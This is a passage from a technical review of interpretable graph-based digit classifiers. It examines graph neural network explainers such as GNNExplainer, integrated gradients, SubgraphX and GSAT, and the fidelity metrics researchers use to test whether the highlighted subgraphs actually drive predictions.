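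Lapin and colleagues argue that the system's errors support their account. It confuses 7 with 1, both open figures with few corners, but not with 6, which has a loop. They call this "powerful evidence" that the system decides by topology, meaning how the strokes connect.

This is weak evidence, because classifiers that never see a contour graph also confuse digits that look alike. The image-based network in *Multi-Subspace Neural Network for Image Recognition* (2020) has the most trouble with 2 and 7, 3 and 5, and 4 and 9. The sevens it misclassified as twos all had a bar across the middle. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), a study of ballot counting, gives 1 and 7 as its example of digits that software easily confuses. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) shows neural networks misclassifying a 3 as a 2 and a 9 as a 4. Any reasonably good digit classifier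 will make most of its mistakes on digits that resemble each other, whatever it bases its decisions on.

The December results include some evidence against the topological account. The system recognised 78% of the sixes, so it missed about 165. It read 48 of those as nines, which also have a loop. It must have read the other 117 or so as 1, 2, 3 or 7. One of the two concept graphs for 2 has a loop, which may explain some of these errors. It read the rest as digits whose concept graphs have no loop, which should seldom happen if the loop is decisive.

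The pattern of errors also changed between the two papers. Lapin and colleagues attributed the 152 twos misread as threes to the similar curves of the two digits. In the follow-up, only 25 twos were misread as threes, while 111 were misread as sevens. Twos and threes are still just as similar, but Parzhyn and colleagues had changed the costs, the rule for choosing a winner, the training examples and the test set. Their concept graph for 3 had also grown from seven nodes to nine. The errors therefore seem to depend at least as much on these choices as on the shapes of the digits.

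A more informative test would compare the contour system with a pixel network of about the same accuracy, counting how often each confuses a digit that has a loop with one that doesn't. If the contour system uses topology to classify digits, it should make far fewer of those errors.

### Is transparency nearly free?

Lapin and colleagues also argue that their system loses very little accuracy. They compare it with a small convolutional network from Nielsen's 2017 working notes on learning to classify digits from tiny training sets. Nielsen's network scored 84.38% with five examples per class, and they report 82.44% for their own system in this comparison.

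The two tests were quite different. Nielsen's network had to distinguish all ten digits, while the other network had to distinguish six. Nielsen drew his training examples at random and tested on 10,000 images. He also warns that his notes are exploratory and his baselines are not serious comparisons.

Other figures in the December comparison are even less reliable. It lists 69–75% accuracy for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on 500 to 600 examples. Nielsen's notes give almost exactly those scores for 50 and 100 examples, and the follow-up corrects the number of examples. The follow-up also traces the 74–78% accuracy listed for a standard convolutional network to Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset.

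Parzhyn and colleagues compare their 91.1% on ten digits with the same 84.38% from Nielsen. But their 85 original images average 8.5 per class, so a closer match is Nielsen's 92.07% with ten examples per class, on a test set that did not exclude digits with broken contours. Both systems also trained on altered copies of their images. The contour method does well for so little data, but these figures don't show that it beats a simple pixel network, or how much accuracy is lost by making it transparent.

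### Rules that can use missing ink

The Graph Tsetlin Machine, the rule-based classifier in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, is transparent in a different way. It learns clauses, which are lists of conditions joined by "and". Each condition requires a node to have or lack a certain property. When a node meets a clause's first set of conditions, it sends a message to its neighbours, and later conditions in the clause can require that message to be present or absent. A clause matches if any node in the graph satisfies all of it. Each matched clause adds its weights to the class scores, and the classifier picks the class with the highest total.

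The paper demonstrates this on strings of five letters, where the task is to detect three As in a row. One learned clause requires a node to be an A, its left neighbour to be an A, and its right neighbour not to be anything other than an A. This clause matches the string BAAAE, adding 6 to the "yes" score and −5 to the "no" score, and the classifier answers correctly. The published walk-through drops one "not" from the clause and so marks the third A as the match instead of the middle one. A reader can catch the mistake because the clause is written out. But if such a mistake can occur with four clauses about five letters, larger sets of clauses will be hard to check by hand.

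Clauses are useful for images because they can require something to be absent, such as the ink in the upper right that would turn a 6 into an 8. The paper illustrates this with MNIST images cut into unconnected patches of pixels, showing ink in red and its absence in blue. It has no such picture for superpixel graphs, but the clauses work the same way there. A contour graph has no background nodes, so a missing stroke shows up only when the graph is compared with another. For example, the edit path from a 6 to the concept graph for 8 would have to insert the second loop.

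The clauses and their weights fully determine the prediction, as the edit paths do in the contour system, but there are so many clauses that they are hard to take in. The machine used 2,000 to reach about 88% accuracy on superpixel digits, while the eight concept graphs of the December system have 55 nodes in total. The paper therefore merges all the active clauses into a single coloured picture. That picture no longer shows which conditions belonged together or how much each clause counted, so it only summarises the decision and could mislead in the same ways as any other heat map.

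Reading a clause back correctly also depends on how the machine stores it. It encodes properties and messages as positions in a string of bits, and if the string is too short, two of them can share a position. When two messages do, a person can't tell from the stored clause which one it requires. In a separate experiment on artificial data, accuracy with the longest message strings was lower with 2,000 clauses than with 1,000, and the paper suggests shared positions as a possible cause.

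## How does a neural network pick out the part of a graph it relied on?

The weights of a trained GNN are much harder to follow than the edit costs in a contour matcher or the clauses of a Tsetlin machine, because the network mixes every region's features with its neighbours' several times before computing a score. Researchers therefore either apply a post hoc explainer to the trained network or build a self-explaining GNN, which selects a subgraph and then classifies from it.

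### Learning a mask over the edges

Most later explainers build on a method from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, and Bahi still calls its formulation the dominant one in 2026. GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph S that is as informative as possible about the network's prediction Y. It maximises the mutual information

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant because the network is already trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction.

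Trying every subgraph is impossible. A digit with 75 superpixels, each linked to eight neighbours, has 600 directed edges and therefore 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of edges. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight ω between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write out the objective that popular implementations minimise:

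−ln P(original prediction | masked graph) + α × (sum of the weights) + β × (entropy of the weights)

The first term preserves the prediction, the second penalizes each edge kept, and the third discourages weights near 0.5. The method then discards the edges with low weights, and the remaining edges form the explanation subgraph.

Suppose the network gives "6" a probability of 0.90 with 40 edges and 0.80 with 10. If α is 0.01 and every weight is 0 or 1, the loss is 0.11 + 0.40 = 0.51 for the larger subgraph and 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32 for the smaller one, so the method selects the smaller one. If α is 0.001, the losses are 0.15 and 0.23, and the method selects the larger one. The size of the highlighted part therefore depends partly on α, which the researcher chooses.

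GNNExplainer searches for a few edges that are enough for the network to keep its answer. An edge's gradient is how much the class score changes when the edge's weight changes slightly. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove for a simplified network that if this gradient stays positive at every weight from 0 to 1, GNNExplainer's information term pushes the weight to 1, and if it stays negative, to 0. This condition is strict, but they found that it holds surprisingly often in practice. When it does, GNNExplainer only follows the signs of the gradients, apart from the penalties, and computing those gradients directly needs much less computation.

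This also explains why GNNExplainer can't distinguish evidence against an answer from irrelevant material. If a smudge makes a 6 look a little like an 8, the mask leaves out the smudge just as it leaves out blank background. He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest running the explainer again with a different target label, here "8", to find such evidence.

An edge mask is also limited on region graphs because it leaves every node's features in place. If a GNN relies mostly on how much ink is in each location, as the benchmark's edge-free classifier could, masking all 600 edges might hardly change its prediction, and the mask couldn't show which superpixels mattered. GNNExplainer can learn a second mask over features, but that mask selects the same features for every node. It might show that brightness mattered more than horizontal position, but not which superpixels' brightness mattered.

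GNNExplainer also has to learn a new mask for every image. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) instead trained one small network, PGExplainer, to produce masks for all images. For each edge, PGExplainer takes the GNN's final values for the two nodes it joins and outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. During training, it samples masks from these probabilities and learns to produce masks that preserve the GNN's predictions across many graphs. It can then explain a new graph without further training.

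### Opening the edges gradually

Integrated gradients answers a different question: "How much of the score does each edge account for?" It puts a gate on every edge, opens all the gates together from 0 to 1, and adds up each edge's gradient along the way:

score of edge e = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂gₑ dt

F is the network's class score, gₑ is the gate on edge e, and t is how far the gates have opened. *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022) applied this method to a network that predicts tumour stage from graphs of tiles cut from tissue images. It scored each tile by combining the scores of the edges connected to that tile.

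Suppose a class score F depends on the gates of two edges, a and b, as F = 2a + 4ab. Edge a contributes 2 points by itself, and another 4 points come from information that must cross both edges. If both gates open together from t = 0 (closed) to t = 1 (open), the gradient for a is 2 + 4t, which averages 4, and the gradient for b is 4t, which averages 2. These averages are the edges' scores, and they add up to 6, the amount F rises as the gates open. Ordinary gradients, taken with both gates open, are 6 and 4, which add up to 10.

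The method split the 4 shared points equally between the two edges. If the information had to cross a chain of four edges, each would get a quarter of the credit. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) warns that integrated gradients systematically underrates information that travels far, because half-open gates later in the path weaken the gradients of earlier gates. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) also point out that the method assumes continuous data, while graphs are discrete. They propose a version designed for graphs.

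Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that even a fully closed gate can mean either deleting the edge, so that the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours, or silencing its message and leaving the rest alone. In the three-superpixel example from earlier, B had a brightness of 0.6 and averaged its neighbours A (0.8) and C (0), which gave it a new value of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If we delete the edge from C, A is B's only neighbour and B's new value is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If we only silence C's message, B still divides by two and its value stays at 0.5, so the edge from this black patch matters only under the first definition.

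The two definitions always agree for networks whose nodes simply add up their neighbours' messages. They can disagree for GCNs and for networks with attention, which rescale the remaining messages after an edge is deleted. Di Mauro and colleagues build integrated gradients both ways and note that the GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, silences messages. GNNExplainer can also be built to delete edges instead, and the two versions generally rank the edges differently.

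Software usually approximates the integral by sampling the gradient at several points, and too few points give inaccurate scores. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this error by redesigning the network. It replaces the usual nonlinear step with z + θz², where θ is learned, so the class score is a polynomial in the input features. A network with L such blocks has degree at most 2ᴸ, and 2ᴸ⁻¹ well-chosen points give the exact integral, so three blocks need four points. The two-gate example needs only one, because the gradients with both gates half open are already 4 and 2.

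This method attributes the network's score to node features instead of edges and sums the attributions for each node, so on a region graph every superpixel would get its own total. That suits a classifier that mostly measures ink by location. But the method can't explain an existing network of another design, and the user still has to choose a baseline, even though the arithmetic is exact. The formula multiplies each feature's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the brightness of a black superpixel always gets zero attribution, even when the network relied on that patch being empty to rule out an 8.

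### Searching for a connected piece

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that disconnected nodes are hard to understand, so its method, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs. SubgraphX starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time until the remaining subgraph is small enough. It repeats this with Monte Carlo tree search, which favours removals that have led to high scores but also tries ones it has rarely tried before.

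The score is a Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint gain among the players of a game. SubgraphX treats the candidate piece as one player and each nearby node as another. It then draws random sets R of the other players and averages

f(R with the piece) − f(R without the piece)

where f is the network's probability for the predicted class. The question it answers is "How much does this piece add, on average, across different surroundings?"

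This differs from asking what is sufficient. In the example of the scans with the dirty glass, suppose a network gives "6" a probability of 0.95 when it receives both the loop and the speck, 0.90 when it receives either one alone, and 0.10 when it receives neither. Adding the loop raises the probability by 0.80 without the speck, but by only 0.05 with it. The loop's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.425, and so is the speck's. GNNExplainer would tend to highlight only the speck because it takes fewer edges, so a user wouldn't learn that the loop was also enough. SubgraphX gives both pieces credit, but it can highlight them together only if it includes a chain of regions that joins them.

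SubgraphX leaves a node out of a set by replacing the node's features with zeros. On a superpixel digit, zero brightness means black, so a removed region of ink becomes background. The region's coordinates also become zero, which moves it to whatever point in the image has those coordinates.

SubgraphX's search is slow. Yuan and colleagues report that it took an average of 78 seconds per graph on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, compared with 16 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.02 seconds for PGExplainer, which first needed six minutes of training. They also removed the part of the graph each method highlighted and measured how much the prediction changed. SubgraphX did best, scoring 0.55, while the other two scored 0.19 and 0.18. However, its search already maximises something close to what this test measures.

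### Building the selection into the classifier

All these explainers run the finished network on altered graphs that were not in its training data. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, argue that this makes the explanations unreliable. When they retrained the networks from different random starting points, the quality of the highlighted subgraphs varied widely. On a dataset of molecules, PGExplainer and a similar method found good subgraphs in the first five to ten passes through the data, then got worse even as their own training loss improved. Without known right answers, a user couldn't tell when to stop training the explainer.

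A self-explaining GNN trains the selection and the classification together:

f(G) = g(e(G))

The extractor e takes the whole graph G and returns a subgraph, and the classifier g predicts from that subgraph. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) finds that most self-explaining GNNs still use subgraphs as explanations.

Miao and colleagues call their version graph stochastic attention, or GSAT. In training, it works as follows:

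1. A GNN processes the whole graph and computes a list of numbers for each node.
2. For every edge, a small network turns the numbers of its two end nodes into a probability p.
3. GSAT keeps each edge with its probability p and drops it otherwise, using a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through.
4. The same GNN, with a different final layer, classifies the graph that remains.

Without any further pressure, the extractor could set every p to 1 and highlight everything. GSAT therefore limits how much the sampled graph S can reveal about the original graph G. It aims to maximise

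I(S; Y) − β × I(S; G)

where I is mutual information, Y is now the correct label and β sets the strength of the limit. This is called an information bottleneck. Neither term can be computed directly, so Miao and colleagues use a bound for each. The first becomes the usual classification loss. For the second, they compare the extractor with a reference that ignores the image and keeps every edge with the same probability r. Because GSAT samples the edges independently, the comparison is a sum with one term per edge:

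p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

For an edge with p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, this is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. A nat is a unit of information, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats. With β = 1, keeping this edge nine times out of ten instead of half the time adds 0.37 to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if it raises the average log-probability of the correct label by more than 0.37. Raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.87 would be just enough.

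Miao and colleagues use r = 0.7 by default, which changes the costs:

| Probability of keeping the edge | Penalty with r = 0.5 | Penalty with r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

With r = 0.7, the penalty for always dropping an edge is over three times the penalty for always keeping it. Unlike GNNExplainer's penalty, this one therefore doesn't reward small subgraphs. It pulls p towards 0.7 for edges that don't help, while the classification loss pushes p towards 1 for useful ones. The explanation highlights the edges with the highest p.

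The selection does not reduce accuracy on MNIST superpixel graphs. Miao and colleagues report 96.2% with GSAT and 95.7% for the same GNN without it. In their ablation tests, performance fell the most when they used p as a fixed weight instead of sampling, so the randomness is essential to the method.

They also prove that the ideal solution is exactly the subgraph that determines the label, even if other parts of the graph correlate with the label. The proof assumes that the label also determines the subgraph, apart from random noise unrelated to the graph. Handwritten digits don't fit this assumption, because two people's 6s produce different subgraphs with the same label.

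### Keeping a fixed share of the graph

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes a stricter approach called DIR. An extractor scores every edge and keeps a fixed share, for example the top 40%. The classifier's final prediction uses only those edges and the nodes they join.

DIR's main idea is to pair the kept part of one graph with the discarded part of another during training. One classifier scores the kept part, a second scores the discarded part, and the second output scales the first. Training minimises the average loss over many pairings plus a penalty on how much the loss varies between them. This should discourage the extractor from keeping a part that predicts the label only in certain surroundings. But if every 6 in the training scans has the speck, a kept part containing the speck predicts the label as consistently as one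 containing the loop, so the pairings give the extractor no reason to prefer the loop.

Keeping a fixed share of edges suits digits poorly. From a graph of 600 edges, DIR would keep 240 for both a thin 1 and an 8, though the 8 has far more ink. Those 240 edges could also touch all 75 superpixels, and then the explanation would not rule out any region. GSAT can highlight different amounts in different images, but someone still has to choose a cutoff for its ranked list. Miao and colleagues ran DIR on the superpixel digits and got 88.5% accuracy, about seven points below the plain GNN.

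### Why the design is thought to guarantee faithfulness

The argument for f(G) = g(e(G)) is that the classifier g receives only the subgraph selected by the extractor e, so it can't use anything outside it. If e keeps only the loop of a 6, g must base its answer on the loop. A post hoc explainer can't guarantee that the network used only the highlighted part, because the network receives the whole graph.

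This works only if g received just the highlighted part, which isn't true of GSAT on region graphs. GSAT's sampling removes edges but not node features, so g still gets the brightness and position of every superpixel, and the edge-free benchmark shows how well a model can classify from those alone. Low-ranked edges aren't fully removed either. *i-WiViG* (Obadic, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) describes GSAT as also using each probability as the weight of its edge, so an edge at 0.7 still passes on most of its message. The paper reports that the weights bunched around 0.5 on photographs of scenes, which is why its own model uses a penalty that pushes weights towards 0 or 1.

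Training also favours a narrower kind of explanation than the argument suggests. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model that is always right and makes all-or-nothing selections, the training objectives of GSAT and several similar methods favour the smallest subgraph that gives the same label, which they call a trivial explanation. Suppose one classifier outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs "yes" only if every node has an edge. For any graph where both output "yes", a single edge is a trivial explanation for both, so the explanation doesn't show which rule the classifier uses.

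Trivial explanations work well when the label depends on a pattern being present, such as a particular ring in a molecule. They work less well for a rule like "a loop at the bottom and no ink at the upper right", because the loop alone may be enough for the answer "6". The explanation would then omit the condition about the upper right.

The guarantee also assumes that the extractor does not pass on information through its choice of subgraph. The extractor sees the whole graph, so it could recognise the 6 itself and select one particular black patch in the corner, then select a different patch for a 7. The classifier would only have to learn which patch stands for which digit. Choosing one of 75 superpixels can convey up to 6.2 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Every prediction could be right, and g would have used only the highlighted patch, but a person could not learn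 from that patch why the image was a 6.

GSAT's penalty doesn't rule this out, because it only limits how much information the subgraph carries. It doesn't control whether that information is in the selected regions themselves or in which regions were selected. Joint training doesn't rule it out either, since e and g are both trained to get the label right. Tests on trained models have also cast doubt on the guarantee, and *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) concluded that it is "hard to assert that self-explainable GNNs are faithful by design".

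## How do researchers test whether the highlighted part drives the prediction?

Neither a post hoc explainer nor a self-explaining GNN is guaranteed to be faithful, so researchers change the graph, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. The main difficulty is choosing a change that shows how the classifier used the original graph.

### Removing the explanation, or everything else

The standard scores are Fid+ and Fid−, where "Fid" is short for fidelity. Let G be the whole graph, S the explanation subgraph and G − S the complement. If P is the probability of the class that the classifier chose for G, then

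Fid+ = P(G) − P(G − S)

Fid− = P(G) − P(S)

Fid+ measures necessity, so it is high when removing the explanation changes the prediction. Fid− measures sufficiency, so it is close to zero when the explanation alone preserves the prediction. A good explanation therefore has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. Researchers usually report the average of each over many graphs.

Suppose a scan from the laboratory with the dirty glass becomes a graph of ten regions: four in the loop of the 6, two in its upper stroke, one for the speck, and three for the blank background. As before, the classifier gives "6" a probability of 0.95 when it receives both the loop and the speck, 0.90 when it receives only one of them, and 0.10 when it receives neither. The loop counts as received only if all four of its regions are present.

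| Highlighted regions | Number | P without them | P with only them | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Speck | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loop and speck | 5 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Upper stroke and background | 5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Whole graph | 10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The loop scores well on Fid− but badly on Fid+, because the speck alone is enough to produce the prediction. The speck gets the same scores. Highlighting both scores well on both measures, but so does highlighting the entire graph. Fid+ and Fid− therefore mean little unless the researcher also reports how much of the graph the explanation covers.

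These formulas keep the sign of each difference, as in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023). Other papers use the same names for different calculations. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) takes the absolute value. If the highlighted part was evidence against the answer, removing it might raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.90. Fid+ is then −0.30 with the sign and 0.30 without it, and the second number looks like a success. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* counts only whether the classifier's answer switches between right and wrong, so the loop would score 0 on both measures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses "Fidelity+" for adding parts step by step and "Fidelity-" for removing them, so its Fidelity+ measures sufficiency.

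Some papers merge the two scores. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) reports Fid+ minus Fid−, averaged over explanations of several sizes. A difference of zero is hard to interpret. The loop in the table gets 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. On a clean scan with no speck, a single region of the loop gets 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, because the answer fails without that region and also fails with nothing else. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a combined score that is low when either half is bad:

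2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) ÷ (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

This gives about 0.10 for the loop, 0.32 for the single region and 0.92 for the loop and speck together.

### Removing one region at a time

Most explainers rank the parts of a graph, but deletion and insertion curves let researchers test the ranking without choosing a cutoff. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes regions one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and records the probability after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty graph and adds the regions back in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and has a small area under it, while the insertion curve rises early and has a large one.

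Here are the deletion curves for two rankings of the ten regions:

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck first, then loop | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loop first, then speck | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The area under each curve is the sum of its values, with the first and last halved, divided by the ten steps. For deletion, the first ranking's area is (0.475 + 0.90 + 8 × 0.10 + 0.05) ÷ 10, or 0.22, and the second's is 0.46. For insertion, the areas are 0.89 and 0.65. A random order averages 0.54 on both curves.

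Both rankings have the same top five regions, so their Fid+ and Fid− at that cutoff are identical, and only the curves distinguish them. But the deletion curve is not very sensitive to the order of the later regions, because the probability is already down to 0.10 once the speck and one region of the loop are removed. An explainer could rank the other three loop regions last, below the blank background, and still get a deletion area of 0.22. The insertion area would fall only from 0.89 to 0.86.

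### Is the explanation better than a random one?

An explanation's score is hard to judge without a baseline, so *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* also scored random subgraphs of the same size. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, a self-explaining network called ProtGNN got a perfect 0.00 on a measure of sufficiency, but so did random subgraphs. On an artificial dataset where each graph contains one of two planted shapes, another network's explanations had a Fid+ of 0.01, while random subgraphs had 0.50. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) made a similar comparison for networks that classify single nodes, and only a few of the methods it tested had edge scores that consistently beat removing random edges.

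In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) build the comparison into their benchmark. They remove parts in ranked order until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100, and call the number of removals effective compactness. They then repeat the removals in many random orders. Their main score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than a random order has. Ties count as failures, and 0.5 is meant to represent chance.

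Ties can lower the score of even the best possible order. On the ten-region graph, removing the speck and then part of the loop changes the answer in two removals, and no order is faster. Its pertinence is only 0.71, because half of all random orders also begin with a relevant region and tie with it at the first step. The ranking with the loop first gets 0.27, well below "chance", even though its top five regions are the right ones. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5 and leave a correction to future work.

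Nerini and colleagues produced about two million explanations with eight explainers. In node classification, integrated gradients had an edge pertinence of 0.87, while GNNExplainer had 0.54, barely above chance. GNNExplainer scored much better on ranking features, at 0.90. For most tasks, the researchers recommend a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient. It scored 0.86 on edges and 0.94 on features, and took under 0.03 seconds per explanation.

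The benchmark leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which did not meet its selection criteria. Its tasks concern only single nodes and edges, whereas a digit classifier has to classify a whole graph. The gap between GNNExplainer's edge and feature scores is still a reason to test both on region graphs, where the features contain most of the information.

### A graph with holes is unlike the training data

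The main objection to removal tests is that they run the classifier on off-distribution inputs. Superpixel digits normally have 40 to 75 regions, so if a researcher keeps only a loop of 12, the classifier has to label a graph much smaller than any it trained on. It might predict "1" for every tiny graph, and Fid− would then be bad even if the loop had determined the original prediction. Fid+ can instead overstate a piece's importance, because removing any large piece may change the prediction and make that piece look necessary.

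The same thing happens with molecules. In MUTAG, the usual explanation for why a molecule causes mutations is a nitro group, which has only two edges. Zheng and colleagues argue that the classifier's output on such a fragment can't be trusted because the fragment is too unlike a whole molecule. Amara and colleagues plotted a trained network's internal representations and found that fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules. The network labelled these valid toxic fragments non-toxic.

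Amara and colleagues also tested image graphs, using a dataset called MNISTbin. They compared explainers with two artificial ones: "Truth", which returns the edges that the dataset marks as correct, and "Inverse", which returns all the others. On a score equal to one minus the absolute value of Fid−, Inverse scored far higher than all the others, and Truth got only about 0.5. But the correct edges make up about 24% of each graph, so Inverse kept about 76%. A graph with three quarters of its edges looks much more like a normal digit than one with a quarter, and the score may have measured little more than this resemblance.

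The output on a cut graph is still a fact about the classifier. But the explanation is supposed to describe how the classifier handled the intact image, and the output on a cut graph may not show that.

### Retraining on the cut graphs

One repair is to make the cut graphs familiar. Amara and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Run an explainer on every training and test graph.
2. Remove the top-ranked 10% of edges from each graph.
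3. Train the classifier a little further on the cut training graphs, then measure its accuracy on the cut test graphs.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

Their GInX score is one minus the accuracy in step 3, so it is high when the explainer removed edges that the classifier needed. They tested the method on artificial graphs with planted house or grid shapes. Removing irrelevant edges lowered the accuracy of the original classifier but not of the retrained one, so the original classifier had lost accuracy because the altered graphs were unfamiliar to it. Removing the planted shapes sharply lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy after the first 10%.

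Testing a dozen explainers at nine levels by retraining takes 108 training runs for one classifier on one dataset, and Amara and colleagues recommend the method only for occasional checks.

It also tests a different classifier from the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original classifier relied mostly on the loop, and an explainer correctly highlights it. Once the loop is removed from every training scan, the retrained classifier can learn to use the speck instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the explainer scores poorly even though it was right. Amara and colleagues note that correlated edges can delay the drop in accuracy this way. This probably helps explain why, on every dataset except one of molecules, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the correct ones.

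The retrained classifier can even learn from the shape of the hole. If an explainer cuts a ring out of every 6 and a straight piece out of every 1, the shape of the hole identifies the digit. *F-Fidelity* (2024) calls this information leakage and argues that it makes comparisons between explainers unfair.

On MNISTbin, the GInX score hardly rose. The classifier kept most of its accuracy after most of the edges were removed, and Amara and colleagues suggest that the features matter more than the structure. That agrees with the 95.3% accuracy of the edge-free classifier on superpixel digits. This result also means that removing edges can't be used to distinguish good explainers of digit graphs from bad ones. A useful test would also have to change the regions' features.

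The two benchmarks give conflicting results for integrated gradients. The method had the best or joint best edge pertinence in all four types of task that Nerini and colleagues tried, but Amara and colleagues found that removing random edges did more damage than removing the edges it ranked highest. Both results could be right, because the benchmarks test different things. Nerini and colleagues test how one fixed network responds to its input, which is what gradients describe. Amara and colleagues test whether a network can learn the task without the removed edges. Their datasets and tasks also differ, so these results can't show which explainer is better.

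### Removing only some of the explanation

Zheng and colleagues rule out retraining because a researcher often has access only to a finished model. Their alternative, Robust Fidelity, removes a random part of the explanation instead of all of it and averages the result over many draws. The sufficiency version does the same to the rest of the graph. Removing only a part keeps each altered graph closer to the training data.

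Applying this method to the ten-region graph, with a 30% chance of removing each highlighted region, lowers the necessity score for the loop and speck from 0.85 to 0.22. The answer fails only if the speck and at least one region of the loop are both removed, which happens in 23% of draws. A smaller effect is harder to tell from noise, and its size depends on the removal rate the researcher picked.

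The score also doesn't penalize an explainer for highlighting too much. If the explanation is the whole graph, the speck and the loop regions each still have a 30% chance of disappearing, so the score is again 0.22. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that both this score and ordinary Fid+ ignore irrelevant edges in an explanation, however many there are.

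Their fix is to remove a fixed number of edges, chosen from the average graph size in the dataset. Removing two regions at a time gives the loop and speck a score of 0.37 and the whole graph 0.11, because most pairs drawn from the whole graph include something irrelevant. They tested the fix on GSAT with artificial graphs, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, which should lower the score. Robust Fidelity's necessity score rose slightly, from 18 to 21 out of 100, while their own fell from 54 to 34.

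*F-Fidelity* briefly fine-tunes the classifier on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. No explainer is used to choose these parts, so the holes carry no information about the label. The method also limits how much the test removes. *F-Fidelity* tested its score on images, time series and text, using explainers deliberately made worse by known amounts, and the score recovered their correct order better than earlier scores did. One round of training can serve every explainer, which takes much less computation than GInX-Eval. However, the fine-tuned classifier is not the original, and training with missing parts may make it rely on several clues where it used to rely on one.

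### Swapping in another background

Replacing the removed part of a graph can also keep the graph at a normal size. To measure sufficiency, Azzolin and colleagues keep the explanation and replace its complement (the rest of the graph) with the complement from another graph in the dataset. If the explanation is sufficient, the prediction should stay the same.

In images, when the loop of a 6 is pasted onto the background of a 7, their regions can overlap or leave gaps because they come from different segmentations, so researchers have to decide which regions to join. The new background may also contain evidence for a 7 if the explainer missed part of its stroke. A changed prediction then no longer shows that the loop was insufficient, because the leftover stroke may have caused the change.

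The choice of replacement can also change which method looks best. Azzolin and colleagues compared GSAT with LECI, a GNN designed to cope with shifted data. LECI scored higher on sufficiency (81 to 78) when they swapped complements and removed some random edges, but GSAT scored higher (84 to 82) when they only removed random edges. The results varied by up to three points between training runs, so this reversal could be noise.

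Their mathematical argument doesn't depend on it. They show that nearly all these scores average the effect of a set of allowed changes on the output, and differ only in which changes they allow and how they measure the effect. They then prove that the same explanation can score at opposite ends of the scale under two different sets of allowed changes.

The common scores only remove or weaken what is already in the image, so they don't measure whether the classifier relied on an area being empty. For example, when a test only deletes parts of a 6, the highlighted loop is almost perfectly sufficient, with a Fid− of 0.05. But if the test can also add ink, it can close a second loop in the upper right and turn the digit into an 8. The classifier then no longer answers "6", even though the highlighted loop is unchanged.

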